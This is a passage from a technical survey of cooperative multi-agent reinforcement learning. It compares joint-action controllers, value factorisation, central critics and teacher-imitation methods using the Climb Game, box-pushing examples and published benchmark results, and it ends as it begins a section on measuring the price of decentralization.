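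A joint learner keeps a separate entry for each of the nine pairs of actions. When one agent plays A and the other plays B, the −30 reward lowers only that pair's entry. The entry for both playing A rises to 11 whenever the team tries it. The controller then picks the pair with the largest entry.

Knowing the table is not enough if the agents still choose separately. Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that learn the values of joint actions and estimate what their partners will do. If two such agents know all nine values but expect each other to play B, each will still choose B because it is the best reply, and they will keep earning 7.

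### Shared information without a shared decision

Bhustali and colleagues tested current deep-learning methods on the Climb Game. They trained each method with 30 random seeds, for 2.5 million steps per run. Each episode had 25 rounds, so the best possible return was $25 \times 11 = 275$.

Both methods that learn over joint actions consistently reached 275. One was the joint Q-network described above, with nine outputs instead of 81. The other, JAC (joint actor-critic), learns a probability for each joint action. A third central method, DCMAC (deep centralised multi-agent actor-critic), consistently stopped at 175, which is 7 per round. DCMAC gives one policy network every agent's information, but the network outputs separate probabilities for each agent, and each agent's action is drawn independently. Bhustali and colleagues scored each run by its best checkpoint during training, so the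 175 doesn't come from runs that reached the optimum and later got worse.

They suggest that the independent draws caused the failure, and the arithmetic supports this. When the team plays A with B and loses 30, JAC lowers the probability of that pair, whereas DCMAC lowers agent 1's probability of playing A, whatever agent 2 does. So if all probabilities start out equal, DCMAC's updates depend on the same averages that led the independent learners to C. DCMAC's network could express the best policy by giving A a probability of 1 for both agents, but it doesn't learn to do so.

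The Climb Game has nothing to observe, so every network received a constant zero as input and DCMAC had no information to share. The test therefore isolates how the methods choose and learn about actions, and it shows that a system can centralise its inputs without choosing actions jointly. Agents that trained with a central critic but acted separately also usually stopped at 175. Methods that fit factorised values to the same matrix (see the next section) rarely reached the optimum. The maintenance experiments in the same paper, covered later, measure the loss in longer tasks.

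### How quickly joint actions multiply

With five actions per agent, the numbers grow as follows:

| Agents | Joint actions | Individual actions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 625 | 20 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 30 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 40 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |

A network with one output per joint action needs separate weights for each output. If 64 units feed the output layer, each output needs 65 weights, so ten agents with five actions each need about 635 million weights in that layer alone. Comparing all the values also takes time. To learn those values, the team has to try joint actions, and *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) suggests that choosing jointly may help only where the team has done so.

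### Choosing one agent after another

A controller can avoid the long list by choosing the first agent's action, then the second agent's given the first, and so on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ACE*, do this with Q-learning. They split each real time step into one turn per agent and learn a value $V$ for the state together with the actions chosen so far. While some agents have yet to choose, the target is the best value that the next agent's action can lead to:

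$$V(s, a_1,\dots,a_i) \leftarrow \max_{a_{i+1}} V(s, a_1,\dots,a_{i+1})$$

Once all $n$ agents have chosen, the target includes the reward and the first choice in the next state:

$$V(s, a_1,\dots,a_n) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'_1} V(s', a'_1)$$

In the Climb Game, the values of agent 1's actions become 11, 7 and 6, the highest number in each row. Agent 1 takes A, and agent 2, whose choice depends on agent 1's, also takes A. The −30 does not permanently lower the value of A because that value is based on agent 2's best response.

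Ten agents with five actions each need 50 evaluations per decision instead of 9,765,625. The team is again a single agent, now with more steps, so the tabular guarantee still applies. A table wouldn't be any smaller, though, because it would need about 12.2 million entries to cover partial lists of actions as well as complete ones. The method saves search time, and it relies on the neural network to estimate values for combinations it has never tried.

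Li and colleagues also apply the discount at every turn, which the equations above don't show. The effective discount per real step therefore depends on the team's size. With ten agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one real step later counts for about 0.90 of its value. Matsunaga and colleagues avoid this in their turn-based method by using a discount of $\gamma^{1/N}$ per turn.

ACE won every game on almost all of the hard and super-hard maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit. In simulated football, it also beat earlier methods, and Li and colleagues report that its sample efficiency (how much it learns from a given amount of experience) was up to 500% higher.

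The Multi-Agent Transformer also chooses actions in sequence, but it learns action probabilities instead of values, which makes it more sensitive to unlucky outcomes early in training. Zhao and colleagues describe a game in which two agents earn 100 if both play B and 1 if both play A, but lose 100 if agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A. If that loss happens early, the update makes agent 1 less likely to play B, so agent 2 gets few chances to learn to respond with B. The order in which agents choose therefore matters, and methods such as *AOAD-MAT* (2025) learn the order along with the actions, although ten agents have 3,628,800 possible orders.

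Zhao and colleagues' controller, CMAT, removes the order altogether. It compresses all the observations into one shared vector, and every agent then chooses at the same time, using that vector and its own observation. In tests with five seeds on nine tasks from StarCraft, simulated robotics and football, CMAT beat the Multi-Agent Transformer, MAPPO and other methods on most tasks. Two fine-tuned versions did best on all nine, but they started from the trained controller and so had extra training.

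One reason to be cautious about CMAT is that the same observations always produce the same shared vector, so the agents still draw their actions independently, as they do in DCMAC. Zhao and colleagues argue that training will attribute a bad outcome to the vector rather than to the individual actions. The Climb Game gives reason to doubt this, because the vector would be constant there and couldn't distinguish one joint plan from another.

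ACPO, the newer method from Matsunaga and colleagues, uses turns without needing a controller at run time. Each agent receives a prediction of what the earlier agents are likely to do, rather than their actual choices, so all the agents can act separately. In a simulated warehouse, where robots fetch and return shelves, ACPO beat MAPPO and two methods that update agents in turn, and its lead was largest with 8 and 12 robots. On a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark, it roughly tied with QMIX. Its average return was higher on three maps and lower on two, and all five differences were about one standard error or less. If each agent works out the predictions for itself, 12 agents need 66 extra network passes per step, and the number grows with the square of the team's size. Sable, a centrally trained sequence model that *Oryx* (2025) describes, keeps a running summary instead, so its run-time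 computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

### Networks that treat agents alike

Symmetry also reduces how much the controller has to learn. If two identical robots swap places, the controller should usually swap their instructions. A network that always does this is called permutation-equivariant, and it doesn't have to learn the same behaviour separately for each robot.

Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build such a network from layers that combine each agent's own input with the team's average:

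$$f(x)_i = v(x_i) + \tanh\big(w(\bar{x})\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s input, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all agents, and $v$ and $w$ are small networks that every agent shares. The tanh function keeps the team's part between −1 and 1 so it doesn't outweigh the agent's own information. Adding agents changes the average but adds no weights, unless each agent's observation also gets longer. In one test, going from four agents to eight raised the number of weights from 28,357 to 29,893, or 5.4%. In a simpler comparison, the number of weights in an ordinary central network more than doubled, from about 10,900 to 23,720.

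Xu and colleagues added this network to four CTDE methods, so that each used every agent's observations at run time. In the simulated warehouse with four robots, the best model trained with QPLEX, a value-factorisation method, averaged a reward of 23.20, while the best model with the central network averaged 44.57. On a StarCraft map with 27 units against 30, the original and central versions both reached a 100% win rate, but the central versions reached it sooner. The central versions also did better in Spread, where agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Xu and colleagues had stopped the agents in that task from observing each other, which gave the central network a clear advantage in information.

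These gains probably come more from shared information than from joint choice. The network outputs action values for each agent, not a value for each joint action, and each agent takes its own highest-valued action. In the Climb Game, where there is no information to share, the network would have the same difficulty as the method it was added to. Symmetry also causes a problem when agents need different roles because, as Xu and colleagues show, two agents with identical inputs must get identical outputs. If two robots in the same situation have to go to different docks, the controller needs something to tell them apart, such as an identity number, a different history or a random draw.

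### Coordination graphs

Many agents affect only a few others directly. A traffic signal, for example, depends mostly on the neighbouring junctions. A coordination graph uses this by connecting the agents that need to coordinate and adding up a value for each agent and each connected pair:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i q_i(s,a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j)$$

$E$ is the set of connections. Guestrin, Koller and Parr used factored values of this kind for planning in 2001, and Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson combined coordination graphs with deep Q-learning in 2020.

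Suppose ten junctions stand in a row, with five signal settings each. The nine connections between neighbouring junctions need $9 \times 25 = 225$ pair values. To find the best joint action, the controller first finds the best setting of junction 10 for each setting of junction 9, and records both the setting and the resulting value. It then drops junction 10 and repeats the process for junctions 8 and 9, and so on along the row. At junction 1, it picks the best setting, then uses the recorded settings to work back along the row to junction 10. This takes about 225 comparisons and gives the exact best joint action for the estimated values.

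A coordination graph also handles the Climb Game, because one connection between the two agents can hold all nine values. Dense connections make the best combination of actions harder to find. If all ten junctions affected each other, the 45 pairs would need only 1,125 values, but finding the exact best combination could again require searching millions of combinations. In practice, controllers then pass estimates between neighbours for a few rounds and accept an approximate answer. Pair values also can't fully represent effects that need three agents, such as a reward the team earns only if three robots all push.

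*Coordination Matters* (2026) includes a related central method, the factorised deep Q-network, which also splits the joint action space to avoid listing every combination of the agents' actions.

### Sampling actions or agents

A controller can also evaluate only some of the joint actions. In *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024) use a network that takes an action as input and outputs one value, so its size doesn't depend on the number of possible actions. At each decision, the method evaluates a sample of candidate actions and takes the best. A second network learns to propose candidates similar to those that scored well before. They tested this on simulated bodies with up to 38 separately controlled dimensions and three settings for each, which gives about $1.35 \times 10^{18}$ combinations. These were single-agent tasks,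 but a team's joint action has the same form, with one dimension per agent.

The controller's choice depends heavily on which joint actions are proposed. If it drew 100 of the 9,765,625 joint actions at random, the chance of including the best one would be about 0.001%. A learned proposal network does far better when good actions resemble each other, but in a game like the Climb Game it could keep proposing B and miss A.

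Anand and Qu sample agents instead of actions. They study one global agent whose decisions affect many similar local agents, such as a power company that sets a signal for its customers. This is hard because there are so many possible states. If each of 100 customers is either using power or not, there are $2^{100}$ combinations. Since the customers are otherwise alike, the global agent needs to know only how many are using power, which leaves 101 cases. With more states per customer, the number of possible counts also grows large, so the method learns from a random sample of $k$ customers and draws a new sample for each decision.

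Anand and Qu prove that the loss from sampling shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, apart from an error in estimating the values. Halving this loss therefore requires four times as many sampled agents. The local agents in this model don't choose actions, so sampling them reduces the number of states but doesn't solve the problem of joint actions. The method can send different instructions to different types of agent, but each type adds to the global agent's list of actions. An agent with unusual needs influences a decision only when it is in the sample, which happens one time in ten if the controller samples 10 agents out of 100.

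## Training with shared information and acting separately

When agents have to act separately, the designer can still choose how to use shared information during training. The main options are value factorisation, a central critic, and a central teacher that solves the task with full information and that the agents learn to imitate.

### The IGM condition

A joint Q-function helps separate agents only if each can find its own part of the best joint action without consulting the others. Son and colleagues named this requirement the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) condition in 2019. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives it for a joint history $\mathbf{h}$, which combines the histories $h_i$ of all agents:

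$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

After training, each agent $i$ keeps its own value function, $Q_i$. These individual values don't have to be accurate, as long as the agents' top choices together form the best joint action. This condition also reduces the computation needed for training, because the learner can find the best next joint action by taking each agent's top choice separately.

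Some tasks cannot meet the condition. In the box-pushing task with debris, the controller's choice for robot 1 depends on robot 2's reading, but $Q_1$ cannot use that reading, so no factorisation can match the controller's choices, however flexible its network is.

### Adding the agents' values

Value decomposition networks (VDN) use the simplest combination, a sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

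At each training step, the learner adds up the values of the actions the agents took. It compares this sum with the team reward plus the discounted sum of each agent's highest action value at the next step, then adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference. This can help with credit assignment. If one agent collects a resource while another wanders off, the networks can learn to attribute the point to the agent that collected it.

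A sum is exact only if the benefit of one agent's action doesn't depend on what the others do. In the box task with both sides clear, a robot's push adds 12 if its partner pushes and subtracts 2 if its partner waits. If training samples all four joint actions equally, the best additive fit gives 6.5 when both push, 1.5 when one pushes and −3.5 when neither does. The true values are 10, −2 and 0, so every estimate is wrong, but both robots still choose to push.

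In the Climb Game, the errors do change the choice. Under uniform sampling, the best additive estimate for a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average, which is −3.44. For both agents playing A, this gives −6.33 − 6.33 + 3.44 = −9.22. The table shows each true reward followed by its estimate:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
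| Agent 1 plays A | 11 → −9.2 | −30 → −8.6 | 0 → −1.2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 → −10.6 | 7 → −9.9 | 0 → −2.6 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 → 0.8 | 6 → 1.4 | 5 → 8.8 |

Both agents therefore choose C and earn 5. The estimate for the best cell is about 20 points too low because the two −30 rewards lower each agent's value for A, and the sum has no term for both agents choosing A.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. In a one-shot game where the agents explore independently, the best additive fit always ranks an agent's actions by their average reward against its partner's current behaviour. An independent learner uses the same ranking, so it fails in the same way. Any advantage VDN has in such a game comes from less noisy estimates.

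### Monotonic mixing

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX allows only non-negative weights in its mixing network, so raising one agent's value never lowers the mixed value. A second network generates those weights from the true state, so the agents' values can combine differently in different situations. When every agent picks the action it values most, the mixed value is also at its highest, which satisfies the IGM condition. After training, the mixing network is discarded and each agent acts using its own network.

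Monotonic mixing can represent some effects that a sum cannot. Suppose either of two robots can complete a job that earns a reward of 1, and sending both adds nothing. The reward is 0 if neither goes and 1 otherwise, which a monotonic function can represent exactly but a sum cannot. If each trip reduces the reward by 0.2, however, the best plan is to send exactly one robot, so each robot's best action is the opposite of its partner's. No monotonic function can represent this reversal, and the best fit under uniform sampling leads to sending both.

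The Climb Game also contains a reversal, because agent 1 does better with A than with B if agent 2 plays A, but worse if agent 2 plays B. Under uniform sampling, the best monotonic fit estimates the cell worth 11 at 4.25 and the cell where both play C at 5. These errors are much smaller than VDN's, but the agents still choose C.

A later version, Weighted QMIX, gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem poor. According to Amato, some set of weights always recovers the best policy. Those weights are hard to find because the method estimates which joint actions are promising using a second, unrestricted network that is still learning.

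### The richer form of QPLEX

QPLEX separates each agent's best value, $V_i = \max_{a_i} Q_i$, from the advantage of each action, $A_i = Q_i - V_i$. The advantage is zero for the agent's preferred action and negative for the others. Leaving out some rescaling by the state, the joint value is:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i V_i(h_i) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{a})\,A_i(h_i,a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

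The joint value is highest when every agent takes its preferred action. The weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the whole joint action, so the penalty when an agent takes a different action can vary with what the other agents do.

This form can represent the Climb Game exactly. Suppose the best values sum to 11 and each agent has an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. When one agent plays A and the other plays B, a weight of 41 produces the reward of −30. When both play B, two weights that sum to 4 produce the reward of 7. The other cells also need only positive weights.

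A network that can represent the right table won't necessarily learn it. Bhustali and colleagues found that factorised methods rarely reached the optimum in this game. In partially observable tasks, common implementations of QPLEX are also less flexible than the theory allows. Amato points out that they compute the weights from the state instead of the agents' histories, so they can't represent every function that meets the IGM condition.

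### Central critics and COMA

An actor-critic method learns policies directly. Each agent has an actor, a network that outputs action probabilities from the agent's own history. During training, a critic estimates the expected return, and the learner uses this estimate to update the actor. With a central critic, the update for agent $i$'s weights $\theta_i$ follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\;\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big]$$

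$J$ is the team's expected return and $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s policy. The $\nabla\log\pi_i$ term is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely, and the critic's value scales it. A local critic instead uses $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, which depends only on the agent's own history and action. Both critics estimate the return of the agents' current policies, not the return a controller could achieve.

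In this basic version, every agent's update uses the same number, so an agent that made a mistake gets credit if the others did well. COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compares the agent's action with the alternatives it had while keeping the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ fixed:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

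The subtracted term is the counterfactual baseline. Suppose robot 1 pushes half the time in the box task. If robot 2 pushes, the baseline is the average of 10 and −2, which is 4, so robot 1 gets +6 for pushing and −6 for waiting. If robot 2 waits, the baseline is −1, so robot 1 gets −1 for pushing and +1 for waiting.

The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient because it doesn't depend on the action that agent $i$ took. The probabilities of an agent's actions always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the sum is still zero when each is multiplied by the same baseline. To keep the calculation manageable, the critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s actions, so the number of outputs doesn't grow with the number of agents.

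Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method for each battle. The table gives the average percentage of battles won. The third column shows a method with a central critic but an ordinary baseline.

| Battle | Best local critic | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
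| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

Both the central critic and the counterfactual baseline helped in every battle. But the central critic used the true state of the whole map, while the local critics had only each unit's restricted view, so some of the gain may come from information about the enemy rather than from a joint evaluation of the team's actions. In the mixed battle, COMA did worse than a simple rule that makes units advance and all attack the same enemy. Amato says that newer methods tend to outperform COMA and that its critic should use the agents' histories instead of only the state.

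### When a central critic helps

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved two results about critics that have fully learned the value of the current policies:

- **Expected gradient:** central and local critics give each actor the same update on average.
- **Variance:** updates from a central critic vary at least as much as those from a local critic.

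For example, in the box task, if robot 2 pushes half the time, a local critic learns that robot 1's push is worth 4. A central critic gives 10 when robot 2 pushes and −2 when it waits. These values also average 4, but their variance is 36. If robot 1 also pushes half the time, COMA's baseline turns them into +6 and −1, with an average of 2.5 and a variance of 12.25, while a local critic with an ordinary baseline always gives 2.5.

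Hidden information adds more variance. Even if the other agents always act the same way after a given history, an agent can't observe which history they have had. A local critic averages over the possible histories, while a central critic gives a different value for each.

The results also explain why a central critic doesn't solve the Climb Game. The critic can learn that the agents earn 11 when both play A. But against a partner that chooses at random, the updates for A still average −6.33, as they do for an independent learner. Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times and found that agents with either type of critic settled on C.

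The proofs assume that all actors have the same form, that the agents remember a fixed number of past steps, and that both critics use histories rather than the hidden state. They also assume that the critics have converged, which matters most because in practice the policies keep changing and the critics lag behind. A local critic tends to lag more, since the average it estimates shifts whenever a partner changes its behaviour. The choice is therefore a trade-off between the local critic's greater bias and the central critic's greater variance.

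Lyu and colleagues compared central and local critics on many standard tasks, usually with 20 runs per method, and found similar performance on most of them. In Move Box, where two agents can push a heavy box to a near goal worth 10 or a far one worth 100, agents trained with either critic pushed it to the near goal. The central critic did worse in several navigation tasks and in a task where agents must open the correct door at the same moment. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target simultaneously, the central critic's performance fell noticeably relative to the local critic's when the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12, as the variance result would suggest.

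### A comparison of eight algorithms

A more recent benchmark, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), tests both factorisation and central critics under the same team reward. It simulates pairs of vehicles that share four radio channels. Each pair is an agent that chooses a channel and a transmission power, and agents on the same channel interfere with each other. The reward combines data rates with the prompt delivery of safety messages.

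Wang and colleagues trained four independent and four CTDE algorithms with five random seeds. Four learn action values: VDN, QMIX, IDQN (independent deep Q-networks) and Hys-IDQN, a variant of IDQN that uses different learning rates for positive and negative errors. The other four are actor-critic methods. IA2C and IPPO use local critics, and MAA2C and MAPPO are their counterparts with central critics. IPPO and MAPPO use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action.

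The table gives scores for a task in which one policy has to work across many arrangements of vehicles. Random play scores 0, and a search-based reference method scores 1.

| Algorithm | Full state, 4 agents | Full state, 16 agents | Local view, 4 agents | Local view, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Hys-IDQN | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| VDN | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
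| QMIX | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| IA2C | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MAA2C | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| IPPO | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| MAPPO | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

When every agent saw the full state, the central critics made almost no difference. With local views, they added 0.04 to 0.05 for the A2C pair and 0.01 to 0.03 for the PPO pair, including the runs with eight agents. This supports the idea that a central critic helps mainly when it has information that a local critic lacks.

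The learning method mattered far more. With 16 agents and the full state, IPPO scored 0.85 and IDQN 0.35, although both learn independently. The actor-critic methods trained for 10 million steps, against 1.5 million for the value-based methods. But Wang and colleagues set these limits so that each group's performance could level off, and both groups used similar amounts of computation.

Factorisation helped most clearly in a simpler task with four agents, one decision and a fixed arrangement of vehicles. VDN and QMIX found the best joint action in 91% of runs, compared with 68% for the independent value-based methods. The difference in reward was small because the other stable outcomes were nearly as good. Wang and colleagues suggest that factorisation has limited value here because an agent's preference for a channel can reverse when another agent uses it, a reversal that neither VDN nor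 QMIX can represent.

With 16 agents, all the algorithms except IPPO did better with a local view than with the full state. To find out why, Wang and colleagues kept the full-size input but set everything outside an agent's local view to zero. VDN's score rose from 0.35 to 0.60 and MAPPO's from 0.82 to 0.87 in a shorter training run. The improvement therefore came from removing distant information rather than from using a smaller network. An agent given more information first has to learn which parts it can ignore.

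### Teams of language models

Researchers now use central critics to train teams of language models, where an action is a whole written response and the history is a long transcript. The 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* argues that CTDE suits such teams because a critic with the full transcript can learn to recognise duplicated reviews or code that an agent wrote too early. At run time, each agent gets only a short summary and its part of the work, which keeps prompts small and respects access restrictions.

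*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) trains teams to play Minecraft, search the web and use tools. The method adds a small recurrent network that summarises the information available to each agent. During training, this network also learns to predict hidden facts about the task and what the partner will do, using labels from completed episodes. The central critic combines all the agents' summaries, while each agent acts on its own history and summary.

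Chen and colleagues report better results than a plain central-critic method, especially in tasks with many turns. Both methods have central critics, so the comparison measures the benefit of the summaries, not whether a central critic beats a local one. A test with local critics would need to keep the summaries, reward and language models the same. Both methods also give every agent the same advantage estimate, so credit assignment remains a problem.

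### Learning from a central value without factorising it

Decentralized Asymmetric DQN, or Dec-ADQN, trains separate value functions without requiring them to combine into a joint one. Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, first train a central network $U$ that uses the true state, all the histories and the joint action. It estimates the return if the agents take that joint action and then follow their own current policies. The learner then trains both $U$ and every agent's $Q_i$ towards the same target:

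$$y = r + \gamma\, U\big(\mathbf{h}', s', \pi(\mathbf{h}')\big)$$

Here $\pi(\mathbf{h}')$ is the joint action when each agent picks its highest-valued action at the next step. $Q_i$ uses only local information, so it learns the average of this target over everything agent $i$ can't observe, including the other agents' actions. In Lyu and colleagues' analysis, a local critic learns the same kind of average.

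Bhati and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Dec-ADQN reaches a person-by-person optimal policy, which no single agent can improve by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes that values are exact and that agents update one at a time, and neither assumption holds when neural networks learn together. A person-by-person optimal policy may also fall short of the best joint policy, as when both agents play B in the Climb Game. Dec-ADQN can help only when later steps matter, because a one-shot game has no next state, which reduces the target to the reward and makes the method identical to independent Q-learning.

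Overcooked, where agents prepare and deliver soup, is such a task. With five seeds on each of five kitchen layouts, Dec-ADQN matched or beat independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX. Its advantage was clearest where agents had to share narrow paths or hand over ingredients. In one layout, Dec-ADQN agents learned to pass ingredients across a counter in some runs and to walk around it in others. VDN was the only other method to earn any reward there, and its agents always walked around the counter.

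On simulated StarCraft battles, Dec-ADQN was competitive on most maps but did worse than the factorised methods when unit types and starting positions were random. Bhati and colleagues suggest that this randomness forces each local value to average over too many different situations. Dec-ADQN improved when they reduced the randomness in a follow-up test, although less randomness could help other methods too. They didn't compare Dec-ADQN with MAPPO or IPPO, so the results don't show whether it is the best choice overall.

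### Teachers that separate agents can follow

A central teacher gives agents actions to imitate instead of value estimates. The teacher can find coordinated behaviour that agents exploring separately would miss, but the agents may be unable to reproduce it. The resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

In the box task with debris, suppose each side is clear half the time and the teacher is the controller that reads both sensors. When robot 1's own side is clear, the teacher has it push half the time, depending on the other sensor, which robot 1 cannot read. If both robots copy this 50% rate, they average a reward of −0.125, while robots acting separately can average 1.5. Imitating a perfect teacher can therefore produce worse agents than training them directly on the task.

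Agents acting separately can do worse than a centralised teacher even when every agent sees everything. In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) describe three agents that must each name a number so that the total is 10. A teacher that chooses in sequence can have the first agent pick 3 or 4 at random, the second pick 3, and the third pick whatever completes the total. If separate agents copy these probabilities, the first and third each pick 3 or 4 independently, so the team succeeds only half the time. A teacher that always chose 4, 3 and 3 would avoid this problem.

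Their method, MAGPO, keeps the teacher close to what the separate agents can do. The teacher, which they call a guider, chooses the agents' actions in sequence. In the theoretical version, training repeats four steps:

1. The guider acts in the environment to collect experience.
2. The learner improves the guider's policy using the reward.
3. The separate agents learn to match the improved guider as closely as they can.
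4. The guider's policy is reset to the agents' current joint policy.

The last step stops the guider from building on behaviour that the agents failed to copy. Li and colleagues prove that this cycle steadily improves the agents' return when all agents see the full state and their policies are stored as tables. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the best joint policy.

The practical version replaces the reset with a limit, $\delta$, on how far the guider can move from the agents:

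$$\frac{1}{\delta} < \frac{\text{guider's probability of the action}}{\text{agent's probability of the action}} < \delta$$

With $\delta = 1.5$, for instance, if an agent takes an action 40% of the time, the guider's probability of choosing that action should stay between about 27% and 60%. Training penalises the guider for leaving this range. The agents learn from the reward as well as by imitation, which can move the guider towards behaviour they can carry out.

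Li and colleagues tested MAGPO on 43 tasks with ten seeds each. It beat every CTDE baseline on 32 tasks and every baseline, including two with central execution, on 20. A central controller could always copy the separate agents' policies, so where MAGPO beat central execution, the difference must come from how well the methods learned. MAGPO also clearly beat plain imitation in the warehouse tasks and the number-matching tasks that Li and colleagues designed to expose the imitation gap.

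The results depend on both $\delta$ and the guider. A tight limit worked better on a number-matching task, where the guider tended to learn behaviour that the agents couldn't copy, but it slowed learning in a warehouse task with four robots. When Li and colleagues used the Multi-Agent Transformer as the guider in a task where it performed poorly, MAGPO also did poorly.

Another approach lets the agents communicate during training and then removes the communication. In *CADP* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each agent uses a weighted combination of messages from the whole team, including its own. Once the team performs well, training adds a penalty of $-\log c_{ii}$, where $c_{ii}$ is the weight an agent gives to its own message. The penalty is 0.69 at a weight of 0.5 and falls to zero at a weight of 1, when the agent no longer uses the others' messages. Zhou and colleagues report better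 results than existing CTDE methods on StarCraft and simulated football. The agents can adjust to losing the messages because they keep learning from the reward, but they can't recover information that only a partner has.

### Choosing a training design

The payoffs, the available information and the number of agents usually narrow the choice:

| Design | Signs that favour it | Signs against it |
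|---|---|---|
| Independent learning with the team reward | Agents observe most of what affects them, or the team is large | Agents must change their actions together to improve |
| VDN | Each agent has a few distinct actions and their benefits roughly add up | The benefit of an action depends strongly on what partners do |
| QMIX | Partners' actions change how much an action helps, but not which action is better | An agent's preferred action reverses when a partner changes its action |
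| QPLEX | Preferences reverse, but each agent can still identify its part from local information | Training rarely tries the best joint action |
| Central critic | The simulator provides useful information that the agents lack | Updates are already noisy, or the critic receives nothing new |
| Dec-ADQN | Tasks have many steps and need close coordination | Starting conditions vary widely, or the task is a single decision |
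| Teacher with a limit, such as MAGPO | A central controller performs well and separate agents can copy most of its behaviour | The controller relies on readings that the agents will not have |

IPPO with the team reward is a sensible first baseline, given its results in the vehicle benchmark. MAPPO is the natural next test because it changes only the critic. If a central controller still does much better than both, training a limited teacher can show how much of the controller's behaviour separate agents can learn.

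## Measuring how much is lost by acting separately

When a controller beats agents that act separately, the designer needs to know how large the difference is and whether better training would remove it. Comparing two learned systems can't fully answer either question, because both may fall well short of the best possible result. A more reliable method is to shrink the task until a planner can solve it almost exactly:

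1. Reduce the number of agents, states or actions until a planner can compute a near-optimal central policy. Keep whatever makes coordination difficult, such as spare capacity or a shared budget.
2. Train the decentralised methods on the small task, using several random seeds for each.
3. Simulate every policy many times and report how far its average cost exceeds the planner's, as a percentage.

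### The price of decentralization

Bhustali and colleagues, who also ran the Climb Game tests described earlier, call this percentage the price of decentralization:

$$\Delta_{\text{dec}} = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%$$

$C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost of the decentralised policy, and $C^*$ is the expected cost of the best central policy. If $C^*$ is 50 and $C_{\text{dec}}$ is 55, the relative loss from acting separately is 10%. This loss can't be negative, because a central controller could always copy what the separate agents do. For a task with positive rewards, the equivalent is the share of the best central reward that the separate agents miss. The box-pushing robots with debris earn 1.5 instead of 2.5 when each side is clear half the time, a loss of 40%, but they lose 4.4% when each side is clear nine times in ten.

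The price has two sources. Separate agents have less information and can't choose jointly, so even their best possible policy may cost more than the controller's. Training may also fail to find that policy. If $C^*_{\text{sep}}$ is the cost of the best policy that separate agents could follow, the price splits into two parts:

$$\frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} = \underbrace{\frac{C^*_{\text{sep}} - C^*}{C^*}}_{\text{information and control}} + \underbrace{\frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*_{\text{sep}}}{C^*}}_{\text{imperfect learning}}$$

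Better training can reduce only the second part. Measuring the first requires an exact solution for the separate agents as well as for the controller, which is possible only for very small tasks. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, computed both for several standard planning problems. No learning was involved, so the losses come entirely from information and control:

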